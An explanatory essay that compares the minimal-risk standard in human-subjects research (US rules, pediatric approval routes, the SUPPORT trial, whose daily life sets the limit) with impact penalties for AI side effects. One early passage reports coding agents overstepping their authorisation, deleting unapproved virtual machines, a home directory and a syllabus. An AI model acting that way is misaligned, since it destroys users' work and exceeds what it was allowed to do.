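# Setting acceptable AI side effects relative to background risk without losing usefulness

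## Minimal risk in research and side effects in AI

Rules for research on people class a study as minimal risk when the harm participants may suffer is no more likely and no more serious than the harm people ordinarily face in daily life or in a routine examination. No study could meet a standard of zero risk, since even a questionnaire can upset someone and a blood test can leave a bruise. Regulators therefore compare a study with this everyday background risk, and place fewer requirements on researchers whose studies stay within it.

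People who build AI systems have a similar problem. A system that acts, whether a robot or a program that runs commands on a computer, causes changes that aren't part of its task. AI safety researchers call these changes side effects. Most are trivial and some are harmful, but a system forbidden to cause any of them couldn't act. Someone therefore has to decide how much is tolerable, and compared with what. US regulators answered this question for human research in 1981, and ethicists have argued about their answer since.

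### The US definition

An ethics board, which US law calls an institutional review board (IRB), must approve a study on people before it starts. According to the National Research Council's *Determining Minimal Risk in Social and Behavioral Research* (2014), the board has to find that the researchers have minimised the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. The benefits that count are any good the study does its participants and the importance of the knowledge it should produce.

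Research that offers participants no direct benefit needs a limit on risk. A patient who takes an experimental drug runs a risk but may get well because of the drug, while a healthy volunteer who gives blood for a study of someone else's disease gets no such benefit. If a review board only weighed total harm against total benefit, a valuable enough study could justify almost any harm to the few people in it. Consent gives adults some protection, but young children cannot give it. The US rules on research with children therefore use minimal risk to help set the conditions under which a board may approve a study that offers the child no prospect of direct benefit.

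Section 46.102 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a minimal-risk study as one whose risks, taken by themselves, do not exceed "those ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in routine physical or psychological examinations and tests. The wording is still in force, and the University of Nevada, Reno's *351. Research Risks*, a policy that the university updated in June 2026, quotes it unchanged. The policy's example is drawing a small blood sample from a healthy person, which is no more dangerous in research than at a check-up.

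The regulation compares the "probability and magnitude" of harm, meaning how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The physician Lo, in *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"*, gives crossing the street, having a blood test and answering questions on the telephone as examples of common risks. Crossing the street almost never hurts anyone but can kill, while a blood test hurts nearly everyone a little. The National Research Council found that boards often misjudge risk by considering only probability or only magnitude. They rate a study above minimal risk because it carries a tiny chance of grave harm or a high chance of slight discomfort, though people accept both every day. Some boards also imagine the most fragile participant possible (the "eggshell participant") and treat that person's risk as everyone's. Boards then demand changes to guard against remote dangers, and those changes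 can spoil the science or stop the study.

The *minimal risk* entry in the University of Washington's guidance for researchers has the university's board consider psychological, social, economic and legal risks as well as physical ones. This broad view of harm helps with the comparison to software, which seldom injures anyone but can easily destroy a year's work.

For adults who can consent, the minimal-risk standard determines how much scrutiny a study gets but doesn't cap the risk allowed. Lo explains that a study within minimal risk may get a faster review instead of a full one, and that for certain types the board may waive or modify informed consent. A study that exceeds minimal risk can still go ahead, with more protection for vulnerable participants, though some riskier research on children needs a national panel's approval. The definition also doesn't specify whether "daily life"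 means that of a healthy person or of the people in the study, and much of the argument since 1981 has been about that.

The European Union's AI Act uses "minimal risk" in a different sense. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes "minimal or no risk" as the class of uses, such as spam filters, left after the prohibited, high-risk and limited-risk ones. Classifying a system this way does not involve comparing its risk with background risk.

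### Side effects

The standard example of a side effect in AI is a robot that breaks a vase. Its designer rewards it for carrying a box across a room quickly, and the vase stands in the direct path. The reward depends only on delivering the box and the time taken, so the robot drives through the vase because that scores slightly higher than driving around it. The robot worked as designed, but its reward left out something the designer cared about.

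Designers could add the vase to the score, but they would then have to add the lamp and the cat too. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) split a reward into one part about the task and another about how to treat everything else. The task part is fairly easy to write because the designer has been thinking about the task from the start. The other part has no natural end because it has to cover every undesirable thing that could happen along the way. They connect this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI in which a designer has to specify both what an action should change and everything it should leave alone.

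OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that family of models, describes a case from ordinary use of a software agent inside the company. A user authorised a coding agent to delete three remote virtual machines (computers that exist as software on a server), numbers 1, 2 and 3. When the agent could not find those names where it looked, it chose numbers 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on number 6 might be gone, and it stopped when the user objected. OpenAI attributes this kind of misbehaviour in coding to both overeagerness to finish and a habit of treating whatever the user has not clearly prohibited as allowed.

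Other users have had similar problems with more routine tasks. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that William Baude of the University of Chicago asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber some pages and lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes, later found to be recoverable from Dropbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records an investor's report that a GPT-5.6 agent deleted most of the files in his home directory during a cleanup. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), said such deletions usually happen when the model tries to create a temporary folder by redefining the setting that tells programs where the user's home directory is, then deletes the real home directory by mistake.

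The robot correctly predicted what would happen to the vase, but its score didn't count the damage, whereas the agent that wiped a home directory was wrong about what its command would do. Lindner and colleagues consider only side effects that would remain even if the system were perfect at maximising its score, which include the vase but not the home directory. The virtual machines are an intermediate case, because the agent correctly predicted that it would destroy something but misjudged whether it had permission. Changing the score is the obvious remedy for the vase. It helps much less, at the moment of acting, with an agent that mistakes a full folder for an empty one, though training on a better score might still teach such an agent to check first. A limit that counts the harm actually done would cover all of these cases.

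Published rates of AI misbehaviour show why somebody has to decide what rate is acceptable. Level 3 on OpenAI's severity scale covers conduct that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without asking. In simulations of the company's own coding traffic, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its family, misbehaved at this level more often than its predecessor, though still rarely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is a clear improvement, but comparing a model with its predecessor cannot show whether the remaining misbehaviour is acceptable. The counterpart of minimal risk would be a comparison with a risk people already live with, such as how often human engineers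 wipe the wrong machine.

### Putting a price on impact

A designer who can't list every harmful side effect can instead try penalizing the system for change in general. This can be done with an impact measure, a formula that scores how much an action changes the world without needing a full account of which changes are bad. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) considered very powerful systems. Such a system could filter spam by shutting down the entire internet. If it also had to leave the world more or less as it was, it would filter a few more messages and stop there, so even a carelessly stated goal would become much safer.

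Most proposals share one form:

total score = task score − λ × measured impact

The number λ (lambda), which is zero or more, sets how heavily impact counts against success at the task. Lindner and colleagues separate three choices in the formula: a baseline, a measure of how far the actual state departs from it, and the weight λ. The baseline is the state or course of events with which the designer compares the system's effects. For the robot, this might be the room as it would have been if the robot had stood still.

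Some invented numbers show how these choices depend on one another. Suppose delivering the box earns 10 points and each second subtracts 1. The straight path takes 4 seconds and the detour 6, so they earn 6 and 4 points, and standing still earns 0. Now let the measure count the moved box as 0.5 units of impact and the broken vase as 1 unit. The straight path scores 6 − 1.5λ and the detour 4 − 0.5λ. When λ is below 2, the robot breaks the vase. Between 2 and 8, it takes the detour, which is what the designer wanted. Above 8, it does nothing, because the penalty for moving the box exceeds the 4 points the detour earns.

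Suppose instead that the measure is poor and counts the broken vase as only 0.2 units, perhaps because the pieces hardly move. The straight path now scores 6 − 0.7λ. The detour overtakes it only when λ exceeds 10, and by then standing still scores higher than both, so no value of λ produces the detour. Tuning the weight cannot make up for a measure that misses what people care about, and a designer who raises λ after seeing a broken vase may end up with an idle robot.

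The baseline can also be unsafe. Doing nothing is a safe default for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that it would probably cause a crash if the AI were driving a car on a motorway.

Because λ only weighs the impact penalty against the task score, a large enough gain at the task can outweigh the penalty. Similarly, a valuable enough study could justify harming its participants if review boards only weighed total benefits against total harms. Armstrong and Levinstein address this by capping the task score at a level the system can easily come close to, while leaving the penalty uncapped, so that past a certain point further success cannot offset more impact.

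### Can the limit come from ordinary life?

The penalty formula can include a limit on side effects, but it doesn't provide a way to choose one. It penalizes every departure from the baseline, starting with the first, and the designer must decide whether λ should be 3 or 7. In research ethics, by contrast, a study may do some harm, and the limit is based on harms that people already tolerate in ordinary life. The question is whether designers and regulators can set a limit on AI side effects in the same way and still let the system do important work.

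The last condition is the hardest to meet. In a blood study, the bruise is an unwanted side effect, so a board can limit it to an ordinary level without making the knowledge any less valuable. But an impact measure for AI may count the intended work as well as the side effects. The robot in the example received a penalty of half a unit just because the box was where the designer wanted it. Armstrong and Levinstein recognized this problem from the outset and treated it as a separate challenge to make sure that the system's impact is not too low for useful work. Curing a cancer is a large change to the world, so a limit that kept every change to an everyday size would rule out the cure as well as the damage.

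## How an ethics board decides that a study is minimal risk

An ethics board assesses how much danger each procedure in a study adds for the people who undergo it, rather than giving the whole study one risk score. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* (Wendler, 2006) describes how a board can do this for research on children. The board compares the study first with the care the same children would get anyway, then with the alternatives open to them, and only then with ordinary life.

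In an invented example, researchers want to know whether epilepsy slows the growth of one brain region. They plan to enrol children aged five to seven from a hospital's epilepsy clinic, along with healthy brothers and sisters for comparison. Each child answers a questionnaire about sleep and worries, gives a blood sample and has an MRI scan. Many children that age can't lie still long enough, so a doctor sedates them for the scan. The results will not change any child's treatment.

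### What the study adds

The board lists every procedure and crosses out the ones the children would undergo without the study. Under the approval criteria in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, it should count only risks "that may result from the research", not those of treatment people would receive anyway.

The clinic already takes blood from its patients to check their medication. If the researchers draw an extra teaspoonful through the same needle, the prick is part of ordinary care and the study adds only the loss of blood. A patient's healthy sister would not otherwise have had a needle, so for her the study adds both the prick and the blood loss. Some patients are already due for a sedated scan this year, and the study keeps them asleep for perhaps ten minutes longer. The other children, including all the siblings, would be sedated only for the research.

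The same treatment can therefore be research in one place and care in another. Wendler points out that a standard drug counts as a research procedure in a country where children don't normally get it, so the board there has to assess it. He thinks this makes sense, since probably nobody has checked how safe and effective the drug is there.

The federal criteria also tell boards to ignore the long-range effects of applying a study's results, such as effects on public policy. The board considers harm to participants, not harm that a policy based on the study might later do to others. The University of Nevada, Reno lists these long-range effects among the things a board must consider, apparently by mistake.

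### Which procedures may help the child

The board next considers whether each remaining procedure could benefit the child enough to make up for its risk. Wendler's example is a trial of a new malaria drug. Every child gets the standard treatment, half also get the new drug, and the researchers take extra blood. The board reviews earlier experience with the drug, including its use in adults and against other diseases, and asks whether it might be more toxic when combined with the standard treatment. It then compares the drug's balance of risk and benefit with that of the available alternatives, including not taking it.

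If the new drug compares at least as well, Wendler says it poses no net risk, even though it may have side effects. If it compares worse because it is more dangerous or less likely to help, the net risk is the amount by which it falls short. Taking the extra blood doesn't help any child in the trial, so all of its risk is net risk.

When an ethics board judges each procedure separately, researchers can't use the benefit of one to justify the risk of another. Otherwise, they could add a hazardous biopsy to a trial of a promising drug and argue that the trial's total benefits outweigh its total risks.

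The risk can also differ between groups of children in the same study. An MRI scan, for example, is much harder on a child with panic disorder than on other children. Wendler suggests that boards consider excluding a group that faces markedly higher risk, especially when the science doesn't depend on including it.

None of the three procedures in the epilepsy study offers the children any benefit, so all the risk that remained after the first step is net risk. Wendler notes that doctors treating a patient consider any net risk a reason not to go ahead. Research on children may carry some net risk if it is low enough.

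### How likely, how serious, and compared with what

The board now estimates how likely and how serious the remaining harms are. Seriousness includes how long a harm lasts and whether it is reversible. The University of Nevada, Reno asks its reviewers to compare a 1 in 10,000 chance of blindness with the same chance of severe stomach pain, and a 1 in 5 chance of minor anxiety with a 1 in 10,000 chance of it. When a harm is likely but minor, or serious but unlikely, the university's policy lets the board classify the study as either minimal risk or greater than minimal risk.

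*SOP #13 IRB Determination of Minimal Risk* (2021), from the ethics board at the College of St. Scholastica in Minnesota, says members may score the seriousness of a harm from 0 to 10, then score its probability without letting the seriousness influence them. They take the researchers' planned safeguards into account, so a researcher can lower the estimated risk by, for example, having an anaesthetist watch every sedated child. The procedure has no formula for combining the scores. Multiplying them would mean little, because a 9 for seriousness and a 1 for probability give the same product as two 3s, and nobody has shown that a rare catastrophe and an occasional nuisance are equally bad.

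The comparison with ordinary risk is meant to constrain the board's judgement. According to Wendler, guidelines in Kenya and India only told boards to make sure the risk was low, and psychologists have found that people make systematic errors when they rely on their own sense of danger. He proposes that boards compare the net risk to participants with the risks that average healthy children face in daily life, although ethicists dispute which children should set the standard.

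A seriously ill child may have many biopsies, but this does not make another biopsy minimal risk for that child. Frequent blood draws can even make a further one more dangerous by bringing the child closer to anaemia. The board can use the procedures a child would have anyway to identify which ones the study adds, but not to decide how much added risk is acceptable.

For the epilepsy study, the board would probably find the questionnaire minimal risk if someone is ready to help a child who becomes upset. Drawing a teaspoonful of blood is also minimal risk for a healthy child, and for a patient once the board has checked how much blood the clinic is already taking. Sedation is harder to classify because it can depress a child's breathing. A trained team can nearly always correct this, but average children don't run that risk in an ordinary week. A cautious board would classify a sedated scan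 done only for research as more than minimal risk. If a child is already sedated, the board could reasonably classify ten extra minutes either way, depending on the hospital's record of complications.

CSS advises its board to document how it reached the decision. For this study, a useful record would list each procedure for each group of children, along with the care it was compared to and the evidence on sedation. If the hospital's complication rate turned out to be higher than expected, a later reader could see which estimate to revise.

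### What the result changes

A minimal-risk study can qualify for expedited review, which is faster because one or more experienced members can approve the study without a meeting of the full board. The study qualifies only if its procedures also appear on a list that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued in 1998. The list includes questionnaires, MRI scans and small blood samples. The blood drawn from a child over eight weeks can't exceed 50 millilitres or 3 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, whichever is less. The list excludes scans under sedation, so the epilepsy study goes to the full board. The researchers could avoid full review by enrolling only children old enough to lie still, but then they would learn nothing about five-year-olds.

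An ethics board can waive consent only if it finds that the study is minimal risk, that the waiver won't harm participants' rights and welfare, and that the research would be impracticable without the waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

Doing research without people's consent is a serious step, as McRae, Weijer and colleagues (2011) explain in *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?* Research exposes people to risk for the benefit of others, and part of the justification is that they have made the study's aim their own by agreeing to it. Sometimes researchers cannot ask everyone. In one trial in rural Pakistan, researchers divided 180 square kilometres into nine sectors and sprayed the buildings in some of them with an insecticide against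 malaria. Village elders gave permission, but a resident who objected could hardly have avoided the spraying.

The main US rules did not change in substance in 2025 or 2026. In December 2023, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) brought its regulations closer to them by letting boards waive consent for certain minimal-risk clinical investigations. HHS (2024) described its October 2024 amendments as non-substantive. The Congressional Research Service reported in April 2026 that the FDA had not finalised a broader 2022 proposal to align the two sets of rules.

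HHS may make a larger change to exemptions and ethics board oversight. APLU's *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026), from an association of public universities, lists the planned rule at the proposal stage. HHS writes in its agenda entry that it wants to "redirect protective measures toward high-risk activities", which Gill (2026) quotes critically in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*. The journalist Blizovsky (2026) reports in the Hebrew article *Trump Administration Plans to Ease Oversight of Human Research* that the plan would exempt more low-risk studies from review and that HHS acknowledges some research would get less oversight. As of October 2026, HHS had not published the wording of the new exemptions, so it was unclear which studies they would cover.

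### The four routes for research on children

The HHS rules for research on children provide four routes to approval, which take their names from sections of the regulations.

| Route | When it applies | Parents' permission |
|---|---|---|
| 46.404 | The risk is no more than minimal | One parent can be enough |
| 46.405 | The risk is more than minimal, but the procedure may directly benefit the child. The benefit must justify the risk, and the balance must be at least as good as that of the alternatives | One parent can be enough |
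| 46.406 | The risk is a minor increase over minimal, with no prospect of direct benefit. The study must be likely to yield vitally important knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition | Normally both parents |
| 46.407 | The study fits none of the other routes but offers a reasonable opportunity to understand, prevent or alleviate a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare | Normally both parents |

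Researchers must normally also seek the agreement of children who are old enough to give it. A child's failure to object does not count as agreement.

The questionnaire and the blood samples in the epilepsy study fit the first route. For patients who would have a sedated scan only for the research, the board would turn to 46.406, which allows a "minor increase" over minimal risk. The regulations don't define how large that increase can be, so the board has to judge whether sedation by this team is close enough to minimal risk. It must also find that the experience is reasonably commensurate with the children's actual or expected medical, social or educational situations. Many children with epilepsy have had scans before or will need them, which helps the study meet this condition but can't make the scan minimal risk.

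The healthy siblings don't have epilepsy, so the board can't approve their sedation under 46.406 unless it accepts that a family history of epilepsy is itself a "condition". The researchers could scan only siblings who can lie still while awake, or the board could refer the study to HHS under 46.407. The Secretary of HHS would then consult a panel of experts and allow public comment before deciding. A brain-growth study might well not justify that effort, and the researchers would probably leave out the siblings who need sedation.

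Even a large risk can be acceptable under 46.405. A child with cancer can enter a trial of a drug with severe side effects, because the drug may help that child more than anything else available. Research that offers no such benefit needs stronger reasons and closer review as its risk rises. Wendler contrasts this with German guidelines of 1931, which prohibited research that "in any way endangers the child". Such a ban would rule out most early studies of how children's bodies process a new medicine, and doctors would have to guess the dose. A limit on an AI system's side effects could likewise trigger closer review of an action without forbidding it.

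### The dispute over the SUPPORT trial

The first step, subtracting the care people would get anyway, is hard when that care varies between doctors. This problem was central to the dispute over SUPPORT, a US trial that enrolled about 1,300 extremely premature infants between 2005 and 2009. These infants often need extra oxygen. Too much can damage their eyes, sometimes blinding them, and too little can injure the brain or kill. Doctors at the time commonly accepted any blood oxygen saturation from 85 to 95 percent. The researchers randomly assigned each infant to a target of either 85 to 89 percent or 91 to 95 percent, and altered the monitors' readings so that staff wouldn't know which target an infant had.

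In the lower group, 19.9 percent of infants died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2 percent in the higher group. But severe eye disease was less common in the lower group, affecting 8.6 percent of survivors compared with 17.9 percent in the higher group.

In March 2013 the Office for Human Research Protections, the part of HHS that enforces these rules, wrote to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, which had led the study. The office found that the consent form had not adequately described the foreseeable risks of blindness, neurological damage and death. The university's researchers had told parents in the form that they predicted no increase in risk, because all the treatments were standard care.

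The trial's defenders included leaders of the National Institutes of Health, which had funded it, and a group of ethicists led by Benjamin Wilfond. They argued that both oxygen targets were within accepted practice and that nobody had known which was better. An infant outside the trial might have received the same oxygen level because of a doctor's habit or a hospital's policy. They also pointed out that infants in the trial had died less often than eligible infants who were not enrolled. They feared that if regulators treated random assignment as an added danger, parents would wrongly conclude that a doctor's untested preference was safer.

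Critics, including the advocacy group Public Citizen and ethicists led by Ruth Macklin, replied that standard care let doctors adjust each infant's oxygen across the whole range, while the trial kept each infant at one end of it. The researchers were measuring death and eye disease because the choice of oxygen target might affect both, and the critics said parents deserved to know that. The lower death rate in the trial was weak evidence of safety, since the infants who were not enrolled may have been sicker from the start.

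The defenders have a good case about the total risk, because random assignment leaves the average risk unchanged if half of the infants would have been near each target anyway. But the critics have the stronger argument about consent, because random assignment can still change how a particular infant is treated, and parents were deciding about one infant. The University of Nevada, Reno's current policy allows for both points. It excludes the risks of standard care when classifying a study, but lists assignment to the less effective treatment as a possible harm of research. It also says participants should be told about the risks of standard care in the study, even when those risks don't affect its classification.

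The enforcement office suspended its action against the university in June 2013 but stood by its criticism of the consent form. In draft guidance the following year, it proposed treating a risk as part of the research when being assigned to a standard treatment means some participants face different risks than they otherwise would. To apply that test, a board must know what care the participants would otherwise have received, and the SUPPORT infants would not all have received the same care.

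## Whose daily life is the reference

Daily lives differ at least as much as medical care does. A healthy child in a quiet suburb runs few risks in an ordinary week, a child with leukaemia has painful biopsies, and a child in a war zone may be shot. The US definition of minimal risk doesn't specify whose daily life a board should use. Some ethicists favour a relative standard, which uses the daily lives of the study's own participants, so the limit on risk changes with the participants. Others favour a uniform standard, which uses the same reference population for every study, usually healthy people in safe surroundings.

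### How the definition lost its reference group

The ambiguity came from a late edit. In the 1970s a US advisory body, the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, recommended the definition that the federal rules draw on. The Commission compared the risks of research with the risks that "normal persons" face in daily life and routine examinations. Its 1977 report on children referred to "healthy children" instead. The government's 1979 draft of the rules kept the idea but changed the wording to "healthy individuals".

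Eleven public comments addressed that definition. Some found it vague or asked for help interpreting it. Others objected to the reference to healthy individuals and wanted a definition specific to the population in the study. HHS (1981) sided with the objectors, explaining in the preamble to the final rule that it meant "those risks encountered in the daily lives of the subjects of the research". But in the rule itself, HHS only deleted the reference to healthy individuals, without naming another group. The preamble isn't part of the regulation, so a board that reads only the binding text can't tell which standard HHS intended.

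The preamble is clear evidence that HHS intended the relative standard in 1981, but most US advisory bodies that have since considered the question have rejected that standard. The National Research Council couldn't agree on an answer in 2003, but by 2014 it found that a consensus had formed against using the participants' own lives as the reference.

### The case for the participants' own lives

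Familiarity can make a procedure easier to bear. A child who has had twenty blood tests knows how long the needle hurts, while a healthy child of the same age may be terrified. In 2004 an Institute of Medicine committee accepted this point in the National Academies' *Defining, Interpreting, and Applying Concepts of Risk and Benefit in Clinical Research*, but added that a bad experience can also leave a child more frightened the next time, so researchers should ask the child and the parents instead of assuming.

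Many people who run ethics boards seem to discount risk for ill children. The committee cites a survey in which board chairs rated the risk of an unsedated lumbar puncture, in which a needle is inserted into the lower spine. For ill children, 38 percent rated it as minimal risk or a minor increase over minimal risk, compared with 18 percent for healthy children. The chairs weren't reviewing a real study, and we can't tell from their answers whether they thought ill children suffer less from the needle or that researchers may ask more of them.

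A better argument for the relative standard is that a procedure doesn't raise a child's total risk if it is no more dangerous than whatever she would otherwise be doing. While she is giving blood in a clinic, for example, she isn't climbing in the playground. The ethicists Benjamin Freedman, Abraham Fuks and Charles Weijer made this argument in 1993, and *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life* (Binik, 2017) examines it closely.

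This argument supports using each participant's own daily life as the reference, because the study's risk should be compared with the risk that the particular child avoids by taking part. Suppose an afternoon in a study carries a 3 in a million chance of serious injury. For a child whose usual afternoon carries a 5 in a million chance, taking part is slightly safer than staying away. For a child whose usual afternoon carries a 1 in a million chance, taking part adds 2 in a million. Both children could take part under a uniform limit of 4 in a million, but only the first could under the relative standard, which in this respect protects sheltered children more strictly.

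Binik objects that some risks outlast the procedure. A child who takes an experimental drug and then cycles home faces both risks at once. Freedman and his colleagues had claimed only that research risks replace daily ones "to a degree". Their argument is weakest for the people to whom the relative standard would allow the most risk, such as seriously ill children, because joining a study doesn't remove the danger that illness adds to their daily lives. A child with leukaemia isn't playing in the street while she is in the clinic, but she still has leukaemia, and a research biopsy comes on top of the ones her doctors order.

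### The case for one standard

The philosopher Loretta Kopelman's main objection to the relative standard is that it allows researchers to impose more risk on people because their lives are already hard. If the limit for children in a war zone were the risk they face in daily life, researchers could expose them to a comparable chance of death or injury in a study that offers them no benefit, and a board could still classify the study as minimal risk.

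The National Academies committee adopted Kopelman's reasoning. A reading that lets a dangerous study qualify as minimal risk defeats the purpose of the limit. It also puts more of the burden of research on people whose lives are already harder. The committee foresaw a political problem too, since families in poor neighbourhoods would resent learning that researchers could expose their children to more risk than better-off children.

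The committee recommended that boards use the normal experiences of average, healthy children as the reference. The limit would then be the same for ill children and children with abusive parents as for healthy children in safe homes. But the committee didn't think that everything average children go through is a fit comparison. Some US states let schools spank pupils, perhaps with majority support, but a researcher couldn't cite this to classify hitting a child in an experiment as minimal risk.

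In 2014 the National Research Council proposed a similar standard for research on both adults and children. Its suggested definition refers to the "general population", which boards would understand as "healthy persons living in safe environments". The council included safety because healthy people can live amid violence or disaster. The separate US rules on research with prisoners already refer to healthy persons, but SACHRP (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of HHS on human research, also thought health alone was not enough. It advised boards to compare research in prisons with the life of healthy people in safe environments rather than those in prison.

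These proposals no longer describe the average person, because both committees deliberately leave out people who are ill and people who live on dangerous streets. The choice of reference population depends partly on statistics and partly on a judgement about which dangers nobody should have to accept. HHS has not written either proposal into the general definition.

The case for the uniform standard is stronger. Under it, a sheltered child may run a little more risk than usual, but only up to a level that most families accept, whereas the relative standard has no such limit.

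### A fixed limit and a changing estimate

A board can adopt the uniform standard and still take account of an ill child's experience. SACHRP explained how in a 2008 letter that HHS publishes on its website. The board makes this comparison:

risk of the study for the people enrolled in it ≤ ordinary risk for the average person

A study's risk depends on who takes part, but the daily-life risk it is compared with is the same for every study. Familiarity with a procedure affects only the study's risk, and only if it really makes the procedure less harmful or unpleasant.

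SACHRP's *Understanding Minimal Risk* includes cases that show the difference this makes. In one, researchers want to take three bone marrow biopsies in five days from adults with leukaemia, all of whom have had several before. Experience doesn't make a biopsy hurt less or reduce the chance of infection or bleeding, so the study is more than minimal risk. In another, researchers plan an hour-long interview about decisions at the end of life. Terminally ill patients who have discussed such matters in a support group may find it no more upsetting than the average person finds ordinary life, so for them the study can be minimal risk. For people who have just received a cancer diagnosis or lost a relative, it would probably be more than minimal risk.

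The participants' circumstances can also raise the risk estimate. An exercise test at full effort might be minimal risk for trained athletes aged 18 to 30, but not for people aged 65 to 80 with risk factors for heart disease. A three-hour set of memory and attention tests is harmless in itself, but people who use cocaine could lose a job or face prosecution if their participation became known. Under the relative standard, a board might disregard the danger of prosecution because these people live with it every day, but SACHRP counts it in full. Researchers can lower the estimate by protecting the data, for example with a federal certificate of confidentiality and untraceable payments.

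The most extreme case concerns South Asian villages that have suffered a tsunami and persistent civil unrest, where researchers want to hold group discussions about access to relief aid. A villager who criticises the local authorities in front of neighbours may be in real danger afterwards, though probably less than the villagers already face from hunger, illness and violence. Under the relative standard, nearly any study there would be minimal risk. SACHRP does not raise the limit for these villages and classifies the discussions as more than minimal risk, although they might qualify as minimal risk in a safer setting.

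The same division would suit a software agent that works for many companies. Suppose one company backs up its files every hour, and another has no backups and carelessly loses work every month. A mistaken deletion does less harm at the first company, and the estimate of harm should reflect that. But the agent shouldn't be allowed to destroy more files at the second company because of its poor record. A developer who used each customer's own losses as the reference would give the least protection to the customers who already lose the most. Similarly, a self-driving car held to the local standard of driving could be most dangerous where the roads are already most dangerous.

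### Adjusting for age

Supporters of the uniform standard accept one adjustment, for age. SACHRP advises boards to compare a study with the daily life and routine check-ups of children of the same age and stage of development as the participants. Ethicists call this age-indexing. The US rules on research with children borrow the definition written for adults, so the National Research Council warned that without age-indexing, boards using a general-population standard might apply adults' daily risks to children. Those may include the risk of driving to work, which would be a poor limit for a four-year-old.

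A child's age affects both the estimated risk of a procedure and the limit it is compared with. According to the National Academies committee, a procedure that is minimal risk for an eight-year-old may be high risk for an infant. The limit changes because check-ups change as children grow. One standard assessment of newborns includes pinpricks, so researchers who use it as their benchmark could expose infants to something similarly unpleasant. Doctors routinely ask teenagers about sex and smoking, which helps researchers justify a confidential survey on those subjects for fifteen-year-olds but not for eight-year-olds.

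Age-indexing resembles the relative standard in that the limit depends on who is in the study. But everyone who grows up passes through each age, which isn't true of poverty or leukaemia, so a limit that varies with age doesn't concentrate risk on one group for life. SACHRP also treats the risk ordinary at a given age as the most that a board may accept as minimal, and the board must consider whether repeated procedures add up to more than that.

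### Children who fare well

Binik and Weijer argue that the labels "uniform" and "relative" misdescribe the dispute, which is about whether to use the daily lives of healthy children or of the participants themselves as the reference. They have a point about "uniform". A uniform standard only requires a board to use the same reference every time, so even a rule that compared every study with life in a war zone would qualify.

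Binik rejects both candidates for whose daily life should count and proposes children who are "not unduly burdened", meaning children who fare well. They have a high degree of health, happiness and bodily integrity. Their biological needs are met, and they have meaningful relationships, activities that engage their minds and time to play. This standard excludes a child in perfect health whose classmates torment her every day, whereas a standard based only on health would include her and count the bullying as part of ordinary life.

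Binik concedes that there is probably no set of risks that all flourishing children face every day. The standard refers to a range of risks that a flourishing child may meet on a given day, from crossing a street to attending a peaceful rally with a parent. This makes the limit rather loose. One flourishing child may ski every weekend while another stays in and reads, and a board must still decide which child's risks to compare with those of the study.

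People also disagree about what it means to fare well. Binik uses such disagreement against the ethicist Terrence Ackerman, who would limit research risk to what parents may properly impose for a child's education in family life. Good parents differ about what that includes. Binik gives the example of John Stuart Mill, whose father had him learning Greek at three and Latin at eight. Mill became a great philosopher but blamed the training for a severe depression at about twenty. The example is also a problem for Binik's own standard, because the young Mill had more than enough to engage his mind and perhaps too little play, and a board would have to decide how far the mental stimulation made up for the lack of play.

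The proposal may also be circular. Binik chooses flourishing children because good lives contain acceptable experiences. But a board consults the standard to learn which risks are acceptable, and it would need to know this already to decide which children's lives qualify as flourishing. Healthy children in safe surroundings are easier to identify, and using them as the reference would probably lead a board to the same answer in most studies.

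### Wording in other countries

The US isn't alone in leaving the reference open. Wendler compared the guidelines in force in several countries in 2006, along with those of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which researchers use in many countries.

| Guidelines in 2006 | What the board compares a study with | Whose life or examinations |
|---|---|---|
| South African Medical Research Council | Daily life | People in a stable society |
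| Australia | Daily life | Not stated |
| Canada (1998 text) | The parts of everyday life that relate to the research | The participants |
| CIOMS (2002 text) | Routine medical and psychological examinations | "Such persons", meaning the participants |

The South African wording answers the objection about war zones, but it doesn't settle whether a board may use the daily lives of poor or ill people in an otherwise stable society as the reference. Australia used the same words about daily life as the US regulation, so its boards faced the same ambiguity.

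Canada's definition covered research whose risks participants could reasonably be expected to regard as no greater than those in the relevant parts of their own lives. For patients in a leukaemia study, those parts could include biopsies. Wendler thought the Canadian and CIOMS texts both appeared to let researchers expose patients to more risk if the patients' medical care already involved risky examinations.

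Some commentators would fix this by comparing a study's risks only with those of the routine examinations healthy children have. Wendler found that this would rule out nearly all research with any net risk. The American guidelines for healthy children's check-ups recommended measuring height, weight and head circumference and testing sight and hearing. The only invasive test they recommended was a single heel prick at birth. In some countries children have no routine examinations, so a review board there would have nothing to compare a study's risks with.

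These differences matter for studies that run in several countries, because researchers could carry out a procedure wherever the local definition is loosest. SACHRP therefore advised that research done abroad under the US rules for children should use the same uniform standard as research in the US.

### The Baltimore lead-paint study

A 1990s study of lead paint in Baltimore shows how much the choice of reference group can matter. Many of the city's old houses contained lead paint, which turns into dust that young children swallow. Lead can harm their growth, thinking and behaviour. Removing all the lead sometimes cost more than the house was worth, and some landlords abandoned their properties. The Kennedy Krieger Institute, a research centre associated with Johns Hopkins University, wanted to know whether cheaper repairs would work.

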